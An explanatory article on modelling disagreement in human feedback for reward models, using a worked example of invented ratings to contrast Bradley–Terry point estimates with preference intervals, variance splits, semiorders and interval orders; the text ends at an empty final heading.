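# Preference intervals in human feedback: modelling variation across labellers, sessions and prompts

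## How reward models treat conflicting labels

A preference interval is a lower and an upper bound on how good an AI system's response plausibly is, based on people's judgements of it. Developers of language models normally use a single number instead. It comes from a reward model, which they train on human judgements to score responses no person has looked at. The people who supply the judgements often contradict one another and their own earlier judgements, and a single number cannot record either kind of disagreement. No published system seems to build intervals that combine differences between people, between occasions and between wordings of the same request, although the pieces exist separately in measurement theory, psychometrics, decision theory and recent reward modelling.

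### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later work mostly follows, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same request. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which response in a pair the contractors would choose. They then trained the language model to produce responses that score highly on the reward model.

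A *labeller* (many papers write "annotator") is a person who rates or compares responses. A *prompt* is the request that a response answers, and the same request can be worded in different ways. A *session* is one sitting in which a labeller works. Sessions matter because people change their minds between them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them.

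*Utility* is a number for how good a person judges a response to be. Nobody observes it directly. The usual reason for assuming it exists is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that a single utility function represents a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy a few axioms (one is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold for labellers, whose preferences drift while they work and depend on how the question is framed.

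Once a reward model exists, developers can leave the language model alone and use the scores to choose among its outputs. They sample N responses to a prompt, score each and return the highest scorer, a method that goes by the name of best-of-N. They can also change the language model itself. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on the top scorers, and for this Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, suggests sampling 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning is the more elaborate way. Here the language model under training is the *policy*, written $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the objective as

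$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and the KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A large $\beta$ makes that movement cheap. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With a large $\beta$, then, even a small gap in reward moves a lot of probability from one response to another, and mistakes that looked minor in the reward model can become large ones in the policy.

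### The Bradley–Terry model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models. The model is much older than language models. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate the players in a tournament, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It makes the chance that a labeller prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ depend only on the difference between their two scores:

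$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95.

To fit the scores, developers look for the values that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise. For a comparison in which the labeller chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss is

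$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already has a much higher score than the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher. In practice, the reward model $r$ is a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, which is a *point estimate* of the response's utility.

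The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, which they did by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero.

The formula also has no term for the labeller. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that it implicitly gives all labellers the same preferences. If two labellers choose differently, the model treats the difference as chance, as it would a stronger chess player's occasional loss. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research that instead interprets such disagreement as a sign that the item is ambiguous or that people hold different values. A Bradley–Terry fit is the same under all of these interpretations.

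### A worked example

Suppose three labellers each rate three responses to one prompt, from 0 to 100, in two separate sessions. The ratings are invented.

| Response | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 74 | 68, 72 | 66, 70 | 70 |
| B | 95, 85 | 90, 90 | 40, 44 | 74 |
| C | 50, 60 | 52, 58 | 54, 56 | 55 |

Bradley–Terry needs comparisons, so let the higher rating win within each session. Labeller 1's first session gives B over A, A over C and B over C. Labeller 2 orders the responses the same way both times. Labeller 3 puts A first, C second and B last, also both times. Six sessions with three pairs each make 18 comparisons:

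| Pair | Observed wins | Wins the fitted model implies |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 4 to 2 | 3 to 3 |
| A against C | 6 to 0 | 5 to 1 |
| B against C | 4 to 2 | 5 to 1 |

The observed wins total 8 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C. The last column comes from the fit described below.

Write $\pi_A = e^{r_A}$ for the "strength" of A, and likewise for B and C. (These have nothing to do with the policy $\pi$; the letter is standard in both places.) Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, differentiates the likelihood and sets the result to zero. The condition that comes out is that each response's actual number of wins must equal the number the model expects. For A this reads

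$$8 = 6\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B} + 6\,\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_C}.$$

The equation for B is the same with A and B exchanged, so we try $\pi_A = \pi_B$. The first term is then 3, so A must get its other 5 expected wins from its six comparisons with C. That requires $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_C) = 5/6$, or $\pi_A = 5\pi_C$. C should then win one of its six comparisons with each of A and B, which matches its observed 2 wins out of 12. If we set C's reward to zero, A and B both have reward $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$.

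Most datasets do not have such a convenient symmetry, and a computer has to find the strengths by repetition. In Zermelo's method, each pass replaces a response's strength by

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Starting from strengths of 1 for everything, and updating all three at once, the first pass gives A and B strengths of 4/3 and C a strength of 1/3, a ratio of 4. The second pass gives 4.92 and the third 4.995.

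Equal rewards for A and B are the only best fit. As Newman explains, Zermelo proved that the likelihood has exactly one maximum (up to the arbitrary zero) if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. The labels meet this condition because A beat C, C beat B, and B beat A. Without labeller 3, B would have won every comparison and C would have lost every one, so B's reward would increase without limit and no finite set of scores would fit best. For such cases, Newman proposes a prior that keeps the scores near the middle.

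### What the equal rewards hide

All three labellers think response A is decent in both sessions. Two think response B is excellent and one thinks it is poor. Both responses get a reward of 1.61, so someone who saw only the rewards would conclude that it makes no difference which response people get.

The means are different but no more informative on this point. They put B ahead by 4 points, at 74, although nobody gave B a score within ten points of that. The two point estimates differ because comparisons discard margins. Labeller 3's 26-point preference for A counts as much as labeller 1's 11-point preference for B in the second session. To restore the margins, according to Lambert, the Llama 2 team added a term to the loss that requires a larger gap when the labeller's preference is strong, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains. Developers can also train the reward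 model to predict ratings directly instead of using comparisons, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the two approaches and then combines them. With the usual squared-error loss, a model trained on ratings learns to predict the mean rating.

The same comparison counts could also arise in another way. Suppose labeller 1 ranks B over A over C in both sessions, while labellers 2 and 3 each do so in one session and rank A over C over B in the other. The totals for every pair are unchanged, so the fitted reward model is too. But no labeller consistently ranks B last, and the conflict comes from labellers 2 and 3 changing their rankings between sessions. Someone deciding whether to offer B to users would want to know whether labellers disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

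*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. This holds for the reward of a single response, as A and B show, but is too strong for a single pair, because unanimous labels push the two scores apart and evenly split labels pull them together. However, an evenly split pair does look identical to one that everyone finds about equally good.

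Training preserves the tie between A and B. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy produces A and B with probability 5/11 each and C with probability 1/11. At $\beta = 3$, C's probability is close to zero, and A and B still share the rest equally. If the three labellers are typical of users, a third of users would then see a response they dislike about half the time, even though a response that everybody likes was available.

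### Conflict that never reaches the fit

Developers often remove disagreement from the labels before they fit a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three closest judgements and dropped the pair if those differed by more than 2. Otherwise it averaged the three and rounded the result. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the released dataset, but the team left them out when training reward models. The reason given in the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* is that a near-zero average means low confidence and may add noise.

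This procedure discards the pair A and B if two labellers call B better (2) and a third calls A better (−2), because the judgements span 4 points. If four of five labellers prefer B, it discards only the dissenting label, and the remaining labels all favour B. Agreement in the finished dataset is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 (1 would be perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. The figure covers only the labels that were kept, so it probably overstates how much the labellers agreed.

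Ouyang and colleagues saw little conflict on individual items because, to save money, they had only one person label most comparisons. Where they measured agreement between labellers, it was 72.6%. They acknowledge that when labellers disagree, the average preference may be the wrong target, for example when a text mostly affects a minority group.

Halpern and colleagues note that many deployed systems first reduce each pair to its majority vote. On the invented ratings, this makes B the outright winner. The same 18 ratings can leave B level with A, ahead of it, or out of the comparison, depending on processing steps that most users of a reward model never see.

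### When one number is enough

A point estimate is adequate for response A because its six ratings all lie within four points of 70. If every response were like A, keeping ranges would add work for little benefit. A reward model can also be useful when conflicting labels are discarded. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on their filtered averages scored 82.4%, roughly ten points above earlier models, on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model picks the better response. However, RM-Bench assumes that each pair has one right choice.

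The average is also the right target for someone who must send everybody the same response and cares only about the mean rating. They should send B, because its mean is higher (74 against 70), regardless of the spread. This assumes that a 90 from one labeller means the same as a 90 from another. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as the central problem here, ahead of the choice of model: the target could be the average utility, the utility for a subgroup or a single person, or an aggregate that is robust to disagreement. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss fixes the target implicitly, even if nobody has deliberately chosen one.

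Averaging over many items can make disagreement harmless, up to a point. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had each compared responses from six language models. On the 2,885 items where each pair of labellers was unanimous, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet ranking the six models by their average results gave the same order whichever group supplied the labels. Jha does not find this very reassuring, because switching groups still shifts the models' win rates by a couple of percentage points, which matters more when the models on a leaderboard are closer together. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model changes place at 0.28 with six models, 0.86 with ten and 0.9997 with twenty. The figures for ten and twenty models are extrapolated from the six and assume that the shifts are independent and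 roughly normal, so the exact values are uncertain, but the upward trend seems hard to dispute.

Reward models learn from items one at a time, and Jha suspects that they also learn the item-level conflict that the leaderboard averages out. The experiments did not test this conjecture, since they covered only three language models acting as judges, all of which agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. Best-of-N, though, does not average over items when it chooses a response, since one person sends one prompt and gets back either A or B.

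## What a preference interval can mean

A preference interval $[l, u]$ has a *width* of $u - l$. The simplest way to get one from the invented ratings is to take each response's lowest and highest rating. This gives [66, 74] for A, [40, 95] for B and [50, 60] for C. A and B had equal Bradley–Terry rewards, but their widths are 8 and 55, so B's ratings vary far more. We can't tell why from the ranges alone, because B's would be the same if one inconsistent labeller had supplied all six ratings.

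People use preference intervals for different quantities. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that the uncertainty may concern a reward parameter, the probability that one response is preferred to another, a ranking of models or the value of a policy. Even for the utility of one response, an interval can have at least five meanings.

### Five meanings

An interval can describe how much people differ. If we treat each labeller's average over both sessions as that person's utility, B's interval across people is [42, 90]. With more labellers, a developer would normally drop the extremes and report, say, the 10th to 90th percentile.

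A preference interval can also describe how much one person's judgement changes over time. Labeller 1 gave B 95 in the first session and 85 in the second, so labeller 1's interval is [85, 95]. Labeller 2 gave B 90 both times, so labeller 2's interval has width zero.

A *confidence interval* gives a range for the average utility over everyone the developers might have hired, which they can estimate only roughly from a few labellers. At the usual 95% level, if the developers repeated the whole exercise many times with new labellers, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. Many individuals' utilities may still fall outside the interval.

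A *prediction interval* should contain the next label with a stated probability. The standards organisation ASTM explains that it is always wider than a confidence interval for the mean, because a single observation varies more than the estimate of the mean. For example, after thousands of rolls of a die, we know that the average is very close to 3.5, but the next roll could still be anything from 1 to 6.

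Finally, a person may have a range that they cannot narrow any further. Someone who reads a poem might rate it "between 60 and 80", reread it carefully and give the same answer. The table contains no example of this because every labeller had to enter a single number.

*A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of set, which helps with this last case. An *epistemic* set contains one true value that we cannot identify, as when something happened at an unknown moment between two and three o'clock. An *ontic* set is itself the thing described, as when a meeting lasted from two until three. A confidence interval is epistemic, and the spread across people is ontic. The poem's reader may have an exact utility that introspection doesn't reach, which would make the interval epistemic, or no exact utility, which would make it ontic. If the interval is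 ontic, no single number between 60 and 80 is correct, so nobody could test whether the interval contains the true value.

The interpretation also affects which calculations are sensible. Chrisman (2013), in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, studies events whose probabilities are intervals. For one class of such probabilities, learning about one event can leave the bounds on another unchanged only if those bounds were already a single number or uninformative. Chrisman argues that this looks like a defect if the bounds express a lack of knowledge, but is to be expected if they come from approximations in the structure of the model.

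According to *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021), measurement scientists prefer the term "coverage interval" in their standard guide because "confidence interval" has a specific statistical definition that applies only under certain conditions. Developers who attach intervals to rewards should probably be as careful about terminology.

### What more labels do to the width

Suppose the labels are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. The average of $n$ labels has a standard error of $\tau/\sqrt{n}$, so if we know $\tau$, a 95% confidence interval has width $3.92\,\tau/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many labels halve it. A prediction interval must also allow for the variation of the new label itself, which gives a width of $3.92\,\tau\sqrt{1+1/n}$. This falls slightly at first and then stays near $3.92\,\tau$ forever. The range from the lowest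 label to the highest gets wider, because each new label can extend it and none can shorten it. In units of $\tau$, the widths are:

| Independent labels | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next label | Lowest to highest label, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.60 | 4.23 | 2.53 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 3.94 | 5.02 |

The last column comes from SPC for Excel's *Control Chart Constants*, a reference table for people who monitor industrial processes. They like the range because an operator can compute it easily. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) notes that the range grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample size and that statisticians rarely use it for other purposes because its statistical properties are poor.

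This growth is a serious drawback for preference data. If a developer collects 100 labels for common prompts and six for rare ones, the responses to common prompts will seem twice as controversial, even if people disagree equally about both. A scale from 0 to 100 stops the range from growing indefinitely, but one careless click on 0 still drops the lower bound to 0.

An interval between fixed quantiles avoids this. In a normal population, the 10th and 90th percentiles are $2.56\,\tau$ apart however many people the developers ask, and more labels only make the estimates of those percentiles less variable. With six labels the estimates are poor. Statisticians can allow for that with a *tolerance interval*, constructed to contain at least a stated share of the population with a stated level of confidence.

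The plain range does have one attractive property, which doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Suppose $n$ labellers each give one rating, and another labeller from the same population then gives theirs. Each of the $n+1$ ratings is equally likely to be the lowest, and equally likely to be the highest. Ignoring ties, the new rating therefore falls inside the old range with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. In the first session, the three labellers rated B 95, 90 and 40. The range [40, 95] looks generous, but it has only an even chance of containing a fourth labeller's rating. With 100 labellers the chance would be 98%. (Conformal prediction, a way of calibrating the intervals of trained models, generalises this argument.)

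### Separating people from sessions

The six ratings of B are not six independent labels, since they come in pairs from three people. To see how much of the variation lies between the people, write $x_{is}$ for labeller $i$'s rating in session $s$, $m_i$ for that labeller's average and $\bar{x}$ for the overall average. The variance then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,s}(x_{is}-\bar{x})^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i}(m_i-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{between labellers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,s}(x_{is}-m_i)^2}_{\text{between sessions}}.$$

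For B, the labellers' averages are 90, 90 and 42, which differ from the overall average of 74 by 16, 16 and −32. The squares of these differences average 512. Labeller 1's two ratings are each 5 points from that labeller's average, labeller 2's are 0 points away and labeller 3's are 2, so the between-session part is the average of the squares 25, 0 and 4, or 9.7.

| Response | Range | Between labellers | Between sessions |
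|---|---|---|---|
| A | [66, 74] | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| B | [40, 95] | 512 | 9.7 |
| C | [50, 60] | 0 | 11.7 |

About 98% of B's variance lies between labellers, whereas none of C's does, because all three labellers average 55. If the developers had also varied the wording of the prompt, they could have separated out the variance due to wording in the same way.

The split slightly overstates how much people differ, because an average of two ratings still contains some session noise. The usual correction takes the sample variance of the labellers' averages (dividing by 2 instead of 3) and subtracts that noise, which here equals the last column of the table. This gives 758 for B and 4 − 4 = 0 for A, as if the labellers' small differences on A were only noise. But the correction assumes that each labeller drifts independently, and all three rated A exactly 4 points higher in the second session. This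 suggests that something about the session itself shifted the ratings, in which case the steady 2-point gaps between the labellers are real, though three people are too few to settle it.

The split also helps us decide whether to buy more labels from the same people or from new ones. The standard error of B's average is 16 if we treat the three labellers as the independent units, and 10.2 if we wrongly treat the six ratings as independent. With the standard error of 16, a 95% confidence interval (using the multiplier of 4.3 for three observations) runs from 5 to 143, well past the end of the scale. Having the same three people rate B in four sessions instead of two would reduce the standard error only from 16 to about 15.9. Hiring three more people for two sessions each would reduce it to about 11.3, if they varied in the same way. For C, where people do not differ, extra sessions would help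 as much as extra people.

### Equal widths, different responses

The three labellers might rate a fourth response, D, at 50, 55 and 60, each giving the same rating in both sessions. Its range is [50, 60] and its average is 55, the same as C's. All of C's variation comes from labellers changing their minds, so a developer could get a better estimate by asking them again and averaging the answers. Asking again about D would achieve nothing, so the developer might instead find out which users resemble the labeller who gave it 60 and show D to them more often.

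If [50, 60] were a confidence interval for an average, more labels, mostly from new people, would narrow it. If it were a range that a person could not narrow, more labels would not help, and a system that required a single number would produce false precision. If it were a prediction interval, it might already be as narrow as it can get, and its main use would be to tell the developer what ratings to expect.

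Many datasets do not let us separate these cases. For example, most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons have a single label. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that the variation between sessions can be too large to ignore.

### Confidence intervals when labellers differ in rationality

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for the rewards of individual responses while allowing labellers to differ. They assume that a labeller with background $c$ (age, education and so on) has utility

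$$U = k(c)\,r(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Everyone shares the reward $r$. The multiplier $k(c)$, which they call rationality, determines how closely a labeller's choices follow it, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. With a suitable distribution for the noise, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model with an extra factor:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(k(c)\,[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big).$$

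When one response scores 1 higher than the other, doubling a labeller's $k$ from 1 to 2 raises the chance that they prefer it from 73% to 88%. At $k=0$ they are equally likely to choose either response, and a labeller with negative $k$ tends to choose the worse one.

The reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features from a pretrained language model and $\theta$ contains the weights. Rationality, $k$, is a similar sum over the labeller's characteristics, with weights $\gamma$. Doubling every reward and halving every $k$ would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so Liu, Lu and Sun fix one of the weights in $\gamma$. The optimisation problem is convex in $\theta$ or $\gamma$ alone, but not in both together, so their algorithm alternates between small steps in $\theta$ and $\gamma$.

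They prove that, given a good enough starting point and some conditions on the data, the error in the estimated reward becomes approximately normal as the number of comparisons $n$ and the number of steps grow. The 95% confidence interval is then

$$\hat{r}(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S^2\,\phi}{n}}, \qquad S^2 = \big(I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma\theta}\big)^{-1}.$$

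The matrices $I$ measure how much information the comparisons carry about the weights. The subtracted term is the information about rewards lost because the same comparisons must also determine the labellers' rationality. This loss widens the interval, as does poor coverage of a response's features in the data.

This is the confidence interval from the five meanings, applied to a shared reward instead of the average. It shrinks as comparisons accumulate. In simulations at four combinations of prompt and response, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 600 reduced the average width to 53–55% of its original value, slightly narrower than the 58% predicted by the square-root rule. The intervals contained the true reward between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time. The simulated data came from the model itself, so the results could not show what happens when people want different things.

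Labeller 3 is a problem for this model. Suppose the model ranks B above A above C, as the other two labellers do, and fits a separate value of $k$ for labeller 3. The best-fitting value is negative whatever the gaps between the rewards, because labeller 3 reverses two of the three pairs, including the one with the largest gap. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret values at or below zero as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But labeller 3 gave the same ranking in both sessions and may just have different tastes. Enough data would shrink the interval for B to a point without removing the disagreement between labellers.

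The same doubt applies to their results on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from several language models. From 42,306 comparisons, they estimate that being aged 55 to 64 raises rationality by 0.283 relative to the baseline group, with a confidence interval from 0.277 to 0.289. These participants may have judged more reliably, but the estimate would also be positive if their tastes were closer to the shared reward. Fitting the model does not distinguish between these explanations.

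Liu, Lu and Sun also compute intervals for the difference between two rewards and count a pair as a tie if the interval contains zero. Two film reviews with rewards of 0.494 and 0.472 tie, because the interval runs from −1.138 to 1.183. For two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe, with rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, the interval runs from 0.384 to 2.708, so the first answer wins. In both cases a response needs a lead of about 1.16 to win, and a labeller with $k=1$ would prefer a response with that lead 76% of the time. The intervals are probably too wide, because the calculation adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent. Liu, Lu and Sun assume independence because the answers came from different language models, but both rewards use the same estimated weights, so much of the error cancels in the difference when the responses have similar features.

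### What an interval leaves out

A full distribution gives the probability of every range of utilities, whereas an interval gives only two numbers. We can't tell from the range [40, 95] that four of B's six ratings are 85 or higher, or that nobody chose anything from 45 to 84. A response that 29 people loved and one hated could have the same range. We can calculate from the ratings that B averages 74 and scores below 50 a third of the time, but we know from the interval only that the average is between 40 and 95.

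Separate intervals for A and B also don't show who gave which rating. Within a single labeller's session, B's lead over A ranges from −26 to 25, but the two intervals alone would allow anything from −34 to 29. Separate distributions for A and B would have the same weakness, which only a joint distribution of both ratings avoids.

Intervals also follow a different logic from probabilities. As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a set of possible values makes every claim about the unknown value either possible or impossible. If we know only that A's utility lies in [66, 74], then "above 80" is impossible, while "above 70" and "70 or below" are both possible. A probability distribution would have to divide a total probability of 1 between those last two claims.

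Sometimes nobody has the information to make that division. For the reader who rates a poem between 60 and 80, spreading the probability evenly over the range would add a claim the reader has not made, that 65 is as likely as 75. The result would also depend on the scale. If someone has no idea at all, and so gives the interval [0, 100], an even spread implies a 50% chance that the utility is above 50. If we square the ratings first and spread the probability evenly over the squares, that chance becomes 75%. Rating scales have no agreed spacing, so it is hard to argue for one answer over the other, while the bounds cover the whole scale in both cases.

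With only three labellers, developers also have almost no evidence about the least satisfied 5% of users, so any distribution that assigns those users a utility mostly reflects its author's assumptions. With ratings from several hundred people, developers can estimate the distribution itself and would reduce it to two numbers only for convenience.

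## How intervals order responses

A reward model that gives each response one number can compare any two responses, but preference intervals can leave some pairs *unranked*. The usual rule ranks one response above another only if its whole interval lies higher. In the invented ratings, A at [66, 74] ranks above C at [50, 60], but B at [40, 95] overlaps both and is unranked against both. An ordering that follows this rule is called an *interval order*.

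Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of items, a person either prefers one or judges the two equally good. Cantor proved in 1895 that single numbers can represent preferences over a countable set exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive (recounted in Suzuki, 2010, *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*). To leave B unranked, we therefore need to add something to the single number for each response, and the smallest addition is a threshold.

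### A fixed threshold

Utility theory generally assumes that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, is also indifferent between X and Z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected this assumption because people cannot tell apart utilities that are very close. His example, which Suzuki quotes, involves someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We prepare 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between one cube and five.

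Luce's alternative uses an idea from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. A *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect. In a *semiorder*, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ (written $x \succ y$) only if the utility of $x$ is higher by more than some threshold $\delta$:

$$x \succ y \iff v(x) > v(y) + \delta.$$

Luce let the threshold vary with utility, but on a finite set of items this produces the same orderings as a constant threshold.

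We can recognise a semiorder from a person's preferences without knowing any utilities. The theorem comes from Scott and Suppes's *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (1958). In Suzuki's statement of it, preferences over a finite set have the threshold form exactly when they meet these conditions:

- *Irreflexivity*: nobody prefers an item to itself.
- *Intervality*: if $w \succ x$ and $y \succ z$, then $w \succ z$ or $y \succ x$.
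- *Semitransitivity*: if $w \succ x$ and $x \succ y$, then every other item $z$ satisfies $w \succ z$ or $z \succ y$.

A threshold implies intervality. If $w$ has at least as much utility as $y$, then $w$ must beat $z$, because $y$ does. Otherwise $y$ must beat $x$, because $w$ does. A threshold also implies semitransitivity. If $z$ has at least as much utility as the middle item $x$, then $z$ beats $y$, and if it has less, $w$ beats $z$. The harder half of the theorem is proving that the conditions guarantee suitable utilities exist.

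The tie rule that Liu, Lu and Sun apply to their confidence intervals is close to a semiorder. It would be exactly Luce's semiorder if the lead needed to win were the same for every pair of responses.

### Letting the widths differ

A threshold amounts to giving every item an interval of the same width. As Candeal, Induráin and Zudaire explain, we can give each item $x$ the interval from $v(x)$ to $v(x)+\delta$ and say that one item beats another if its interval lies entirely above the other's. If $\delta$ is zero, the intervals shrink to points and we rank items by single numbers.

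Fishburn (1970), in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals*, dropped the requirement of equal widths. If $x$ has lower bound $l_x$ and upper bound $u_x$, an interval order has the form

$$x \succ y \iff l_x > u_y.$$

Irreflexivity and intervality still hold, and any preferences on a finite set that satisfy both can be represented by intervals. Isaak calls this result Fishburn's theorem and notes that infinite sets can need an ordered scale other than the real numbers. Developers compare finitely many responses, so they can ignore this complication.

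Semitransitivity can fail when widths differ. Suppose a new response F has the interval [80, 88]. Then F beats A and A beats C, but B's interval of [40, 95] overlaps all three. No fixed threshold can produce this pattern, because the pattern requires B's interval to be wider than A's. To overlap both F's and C's intervals, B's must cover the gap between them, and A's interval lies strictly inside that gap.

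Without F, a fixed threshold could produce the same ordering as the intervals. We could give A, B and C utilities of 70, 62 and 55 and require a lead of more than 10. A would then beat C, and B would be unranked against both. But this treats all three responses as equally uncertain, so it doesn't show that B is the controversial one. A fixed threshold is plausible for one person who cannot detect small differences in quality, but much less plausible for a group of labellers, who may agree closely about one response and hardly at all about another.

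### Unranked does not mean equal

The Bradley–Terry fit gave A and B the same reward of 1.61, whereas the interval rule leaves them unranked. A tied pair and an unranked pair respond differently to a small improvement. Suppose a developer corrects a typo in A and every labeller's rating rises by one point in both sessions. If A had been as good as B, the corrected version would be better than B. Under the interval rule, the corrected version's range of [67, 75] still overlaps B's range of [40, 95], so the two remain unranked. They would remain unranked even if A's ratings rose by 20 points, to [86, 94].

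Overlap is also not transitive. Interval A can overlap B, and B can overlap C, while A lies entirely above C. Treating overlap as equality would then imply that A equals C, which contradicts the only ranking these intervals give.

Overlapping intervals can cause mistakes in ordinary sorting software. Many simple sorting programs repeatedly compare neighbours in a list and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Suppose A beats C, B overlaps both, and the list starts as C, B, A, with the best response supposed to come first. The program finds that C overlaps B and B overlaps A, so it swaps neither pair. It stops with C at the top because it never compares A and C directly. If the list had started as B, C, A, the program would have moved A above C.

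Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, avoid the confusion by starting from the relation "at least as good as". Two items are equivalent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. The relation is a *partial preorder* if it is transitive and every item is at least as good as itself, even if some pairs are incomparable. Drago and colleagues find it surprising that earlier work on learning from preferences overlooks incomparable pairs, since they say such pairs are common in human judgements.

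A partial ranking can still be useful. A developer can discard C because A beats it, and then needs another rule only to choose between A and B.

### Preferences that separate intervals lose

The interval rule's worst failures involve pairs of responses that every labeller ranks the same way. Suppose response E scores 2 points below A in every cell of the table, with ratings of 68 and 72 from labeller 1, 66 and 70 from labeller 2, and 64 and 68 from labeller 3. All three labellers then prefer A in both sessions. But E's range, [64, 72], overlaps A's, [66, 74], so the rule leaves them unranked.

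As with A and B, the intervals for A and E do not show who gave which rating. They allow A's lead over E to be anything from −6 (if A is worth 66 and E is worth 72) to 10, although A leads by 2 in every session.

Confidence intervals for the averages have the same problem. The labellers' average ratings of A are 72, 70 and 68, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about [65, 75]. For E it is about [63, 73]. Statisticians handle such cases by analysing the difference between each person's two ratings, which removes any variation that affects both equally.

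The ordering misses even larger preferences when responses are more controversial. Suppose someone makes B so much worse that every rating falls by 30 points. The new range is [10, 65], which still overlaps [40, 95], so the original B doesn't outrank the worse version. A response outranks a uniformly worse version of itself only if the ratings fall by more than the width of its interval, which is 8 points for A and 55 for B. The problem grows with the disagreement that the intervals are supposed to record. Hiring more labellers makes it worse if developers use the lowest and highest ratings as bounds.

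Cases like E are probably common. A developer who samples many responses from one language model will often get several that take the same approach and differ only in a detail. Labellers may disagree about the approach but agree about which response carries it out better.

### Keeping a set of utility functions

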